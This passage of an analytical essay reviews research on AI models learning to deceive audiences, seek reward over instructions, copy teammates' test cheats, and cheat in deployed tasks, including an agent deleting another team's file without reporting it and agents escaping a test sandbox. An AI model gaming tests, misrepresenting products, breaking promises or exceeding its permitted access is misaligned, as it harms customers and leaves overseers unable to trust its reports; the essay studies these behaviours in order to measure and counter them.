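For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two drafts. Twenty people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini commented on the drafts and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the drafts that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

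The table shows the results of text feedback on products, candidates and articles that the models had not seen in training. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
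| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in the posts. All this happened even though they had instructions to stay truthful.

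The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in the abstract but come from different versions of the training, so they don't measure a single trade-off. The version that gained 6.3 percentage points raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14% rise is relative and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

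It is also unclear how much of the success came from deception. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, but only 2.6% of its pitches were misleading. Even if all the misleading pitches had turned losses into wins, they would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from pitches that GPT-4o classified as honest, so some of the deception may have arisen in training without helping sales. Training a model on randomly chosen drafts would help show how much of the change comes from rewarding success, but the main results compare the trained models only with the untrained ones.

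The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is harder to explain by selection between drafts. Keeping one of two drafts can at most double the share that contain disinformation, from 1.7% to 3.3%, but Qwen reached 4.0% with the simpler training and 4.8% with text feedback. The difference between 3.3% and 4.8% is only about 15 posts out of 1,024, so some of it may be chance. If it isn't, training made Qwen invent details more often than it had in the drafts it learned from. Market selection alone can't do this, because customers can only choose from what sellers offer.

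Llama's posts, by contrast, became both more popular and more accurate, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. The test for disinformation was also strict. In one of El and Zou's examples, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. The model made up that number, but the error doesn't show intent to deceive.

### What simulated customers leave out

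El and Zou's experiment is about training, although the score imitates a market. Both drafts came from the same model, and no company gained or lost market share.

In a check of one result, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost exactly the rate among the simulated customers. But they didn't buy anything, so they couldn't find out that a watch case described as silicone was made of something else.

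El and Zou's simulated customers never notice deception, so their experiment can't show whether a real shop would earn more by misleading its customers. Suppose a shop earns $10 from a customer's first purchase and another $30 if the customer comes back. Out of 100 visitors, an honest pitch persuades 50 and a misleading one persuades 56. If all the honest shop's customers come back, it earns $2,000. The misleading shop earns more only if fewer than one in seven of its customers notice the deception and stay away.

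El and Zou based their test for misrepresentation on the US ban on deceptive trade practices, so some of the pitches that won over the simulated customers could also get a real company into legal trouble.

Reputation and law probably correct false claims best in sales, where the buyer eventually receives the product. Someone who reads a false post may never find out that it is false, and may not be the person it harms. The largest increase in falsehood in the experiment was in social media posts, where these corrections are weakest, so the result is more worrying for social media than for sales, although it comes from only one of the two models.

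During training, a company could also score pitches by repeat purchases instead of first impressions. That would be less likely to favour claims that customers later find to be false.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but the model notices that the grader rewards even numbers and gives an even one.

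Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four AI organizations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

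To see why, suppose a model can pass each kind of task either with a trick that works only on that kind or by working out what the grader rewards. At first, it is 10,000 times as likely to use the trick as to work out what the grader rewards. Training consists of 1,000 tasks, and each task that a strategy can pass makes that strategy 1% more likely relative to the alternatives.

| Kinds of task in training | Tasks on which each trick works | Likelihood of reward-seeking relative to the trick |
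| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 |

Reward-seeking works on all 1,000 tasks in every row. More variety helps it only by giving each trick less practice.

Selection among Winter's flour mills could also favour the better rule only when conditions varied. Varied training deliberately supplies such conditions, so it may come closer than most markets to what Friedman's argument requires, but it favours a rule for getting high scores.

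Doing what the developers want is also a general strategy, and it earns the same score as reward-seeking whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Varied tasks alone therefore don't favour either strategy, but faulty graders favour reward-seeking. If 2% of tasks reward the wrong behaviour, then at the rate in the example, reward-seeking grows 22% relative to obedience over 1,000 tasks and about 21,000-fold over 50,000. Competition between developers could make this worse by pushing them to train for longer with carelessly designed graders.

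Even the most varied training can't test a model in situations that the training never includes. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker becomes unpredictable when no grader is present, because it has no approval to pursue. Training with graders can't directly select for good behaviour when graders are absent.

### Measuring reward-seeking

An obedient model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically, so Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader to see whether its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that company leaders prefer honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task in which it could keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the work.

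The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

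A second set of tests makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents. In these tests, the invented documents described graders, users and company leaders as having different preferences about trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities.

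The experiment supports the idea that training can select for reward-seeking, but it doesn't test the prediction about variety. Testing that would require training similar models on more and less varied tasks with the same amount of computing. The experiment also provides little evidence about what the market selects, because customers could never buy these versions of o3.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. One possible defence against reward-seeking is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may take a particular shortcut. Taking the shortcut then counts as following instructions, so a reward-seeking model has less of an advantage over an obedient one.

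### Cheating that spreads by example

Software can inherit traits through copying, and perhaps also through imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied imitation in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

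In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. The cheating rate was 94% among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

The agents' behaviour differs from the imitation that Alchian and Vega-Redondo described, in which firms copy whoever succeeds. Success did affect copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the agents saw a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. A behaviour can therefore spread by example even when it fails, which selection alone would not produce.

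Inheritance also requires the behaviour to last. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. These agents seem to have learned something closer to a general rule than a specific action. But when new agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated, not much above the 32%.

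The same limit appeared on a larger scale. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agents cheated on the next problem.

So cheating spread quickly by example but didn't last long. The models themselves never changed, and each agent lost most of what it had learned when its conversation ended. If a developer trained the next model on the agents' accepted work, this temporary habit might become permanent.

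The model the agents use also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When honest agents posted warnings in the networks, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

Nothing in these experiments depended on profit, and no agent was removed for performing badly. They show how a behaviour can pass from one agent to another, but not whether a company whose agents cheat will outgrow one whose agents don't.

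### How much do models on the market cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The tracker covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, and the differences are enormous:

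| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating would be hard to explain if competition forced every developer to sell agents that cheat, as would Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate if customers quickly abandoned such agents. The figures are consistent with cheating having little effect on sales, or with it mattering less than other things, such as price. The market may also not have had time to react, since several of these models were only weeks old.

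An economist can't distinguish between these explanations from a single set of rates without also knowing which models gained customers afterwards. Suppose three models have equal market shares and cheat in 1%, 8% and 60% of runs, for an average of 23%. If their shares change to 40%, 35% and 25%, the average weighted by market share falls to 18.2%, although no model has changed. If the third developer then retrains its model to cheat in only 20% of runs, the average falls to 8.2%. Market selection accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the fall and training for the other 10.

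Customers may also be partly responsible for those 10 points, because a developer may retrain a model to avoid losing sales. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. By December, OpenAI's models had the four lowest cheating rates on the tracker. Embarrassment may have made the company work harder to reduce cheating, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

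Cheating rates also depend on the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated in a British government institute's cybersecurity tests. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, the reverse of the result in Vaid's own experiments. A company choosing an agent to write software can't assume that the one with the lowest average cheating rate on the tracker will cheat least at that job.

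Customers notice some misbehaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, which means cheating to get a better score. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they omit any cheating that users missed.

Public tests can help buyers detect faults, but mainly large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of its runs on the tracker, and Faisal gives a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer can use the tracker to avoid a model that cheats in half its runs, but not to tell one that cheats in 4% from one that cheats in 3%. In Ely and Szentes's model, the faults that spread were those too small for buyers to detect reliably.
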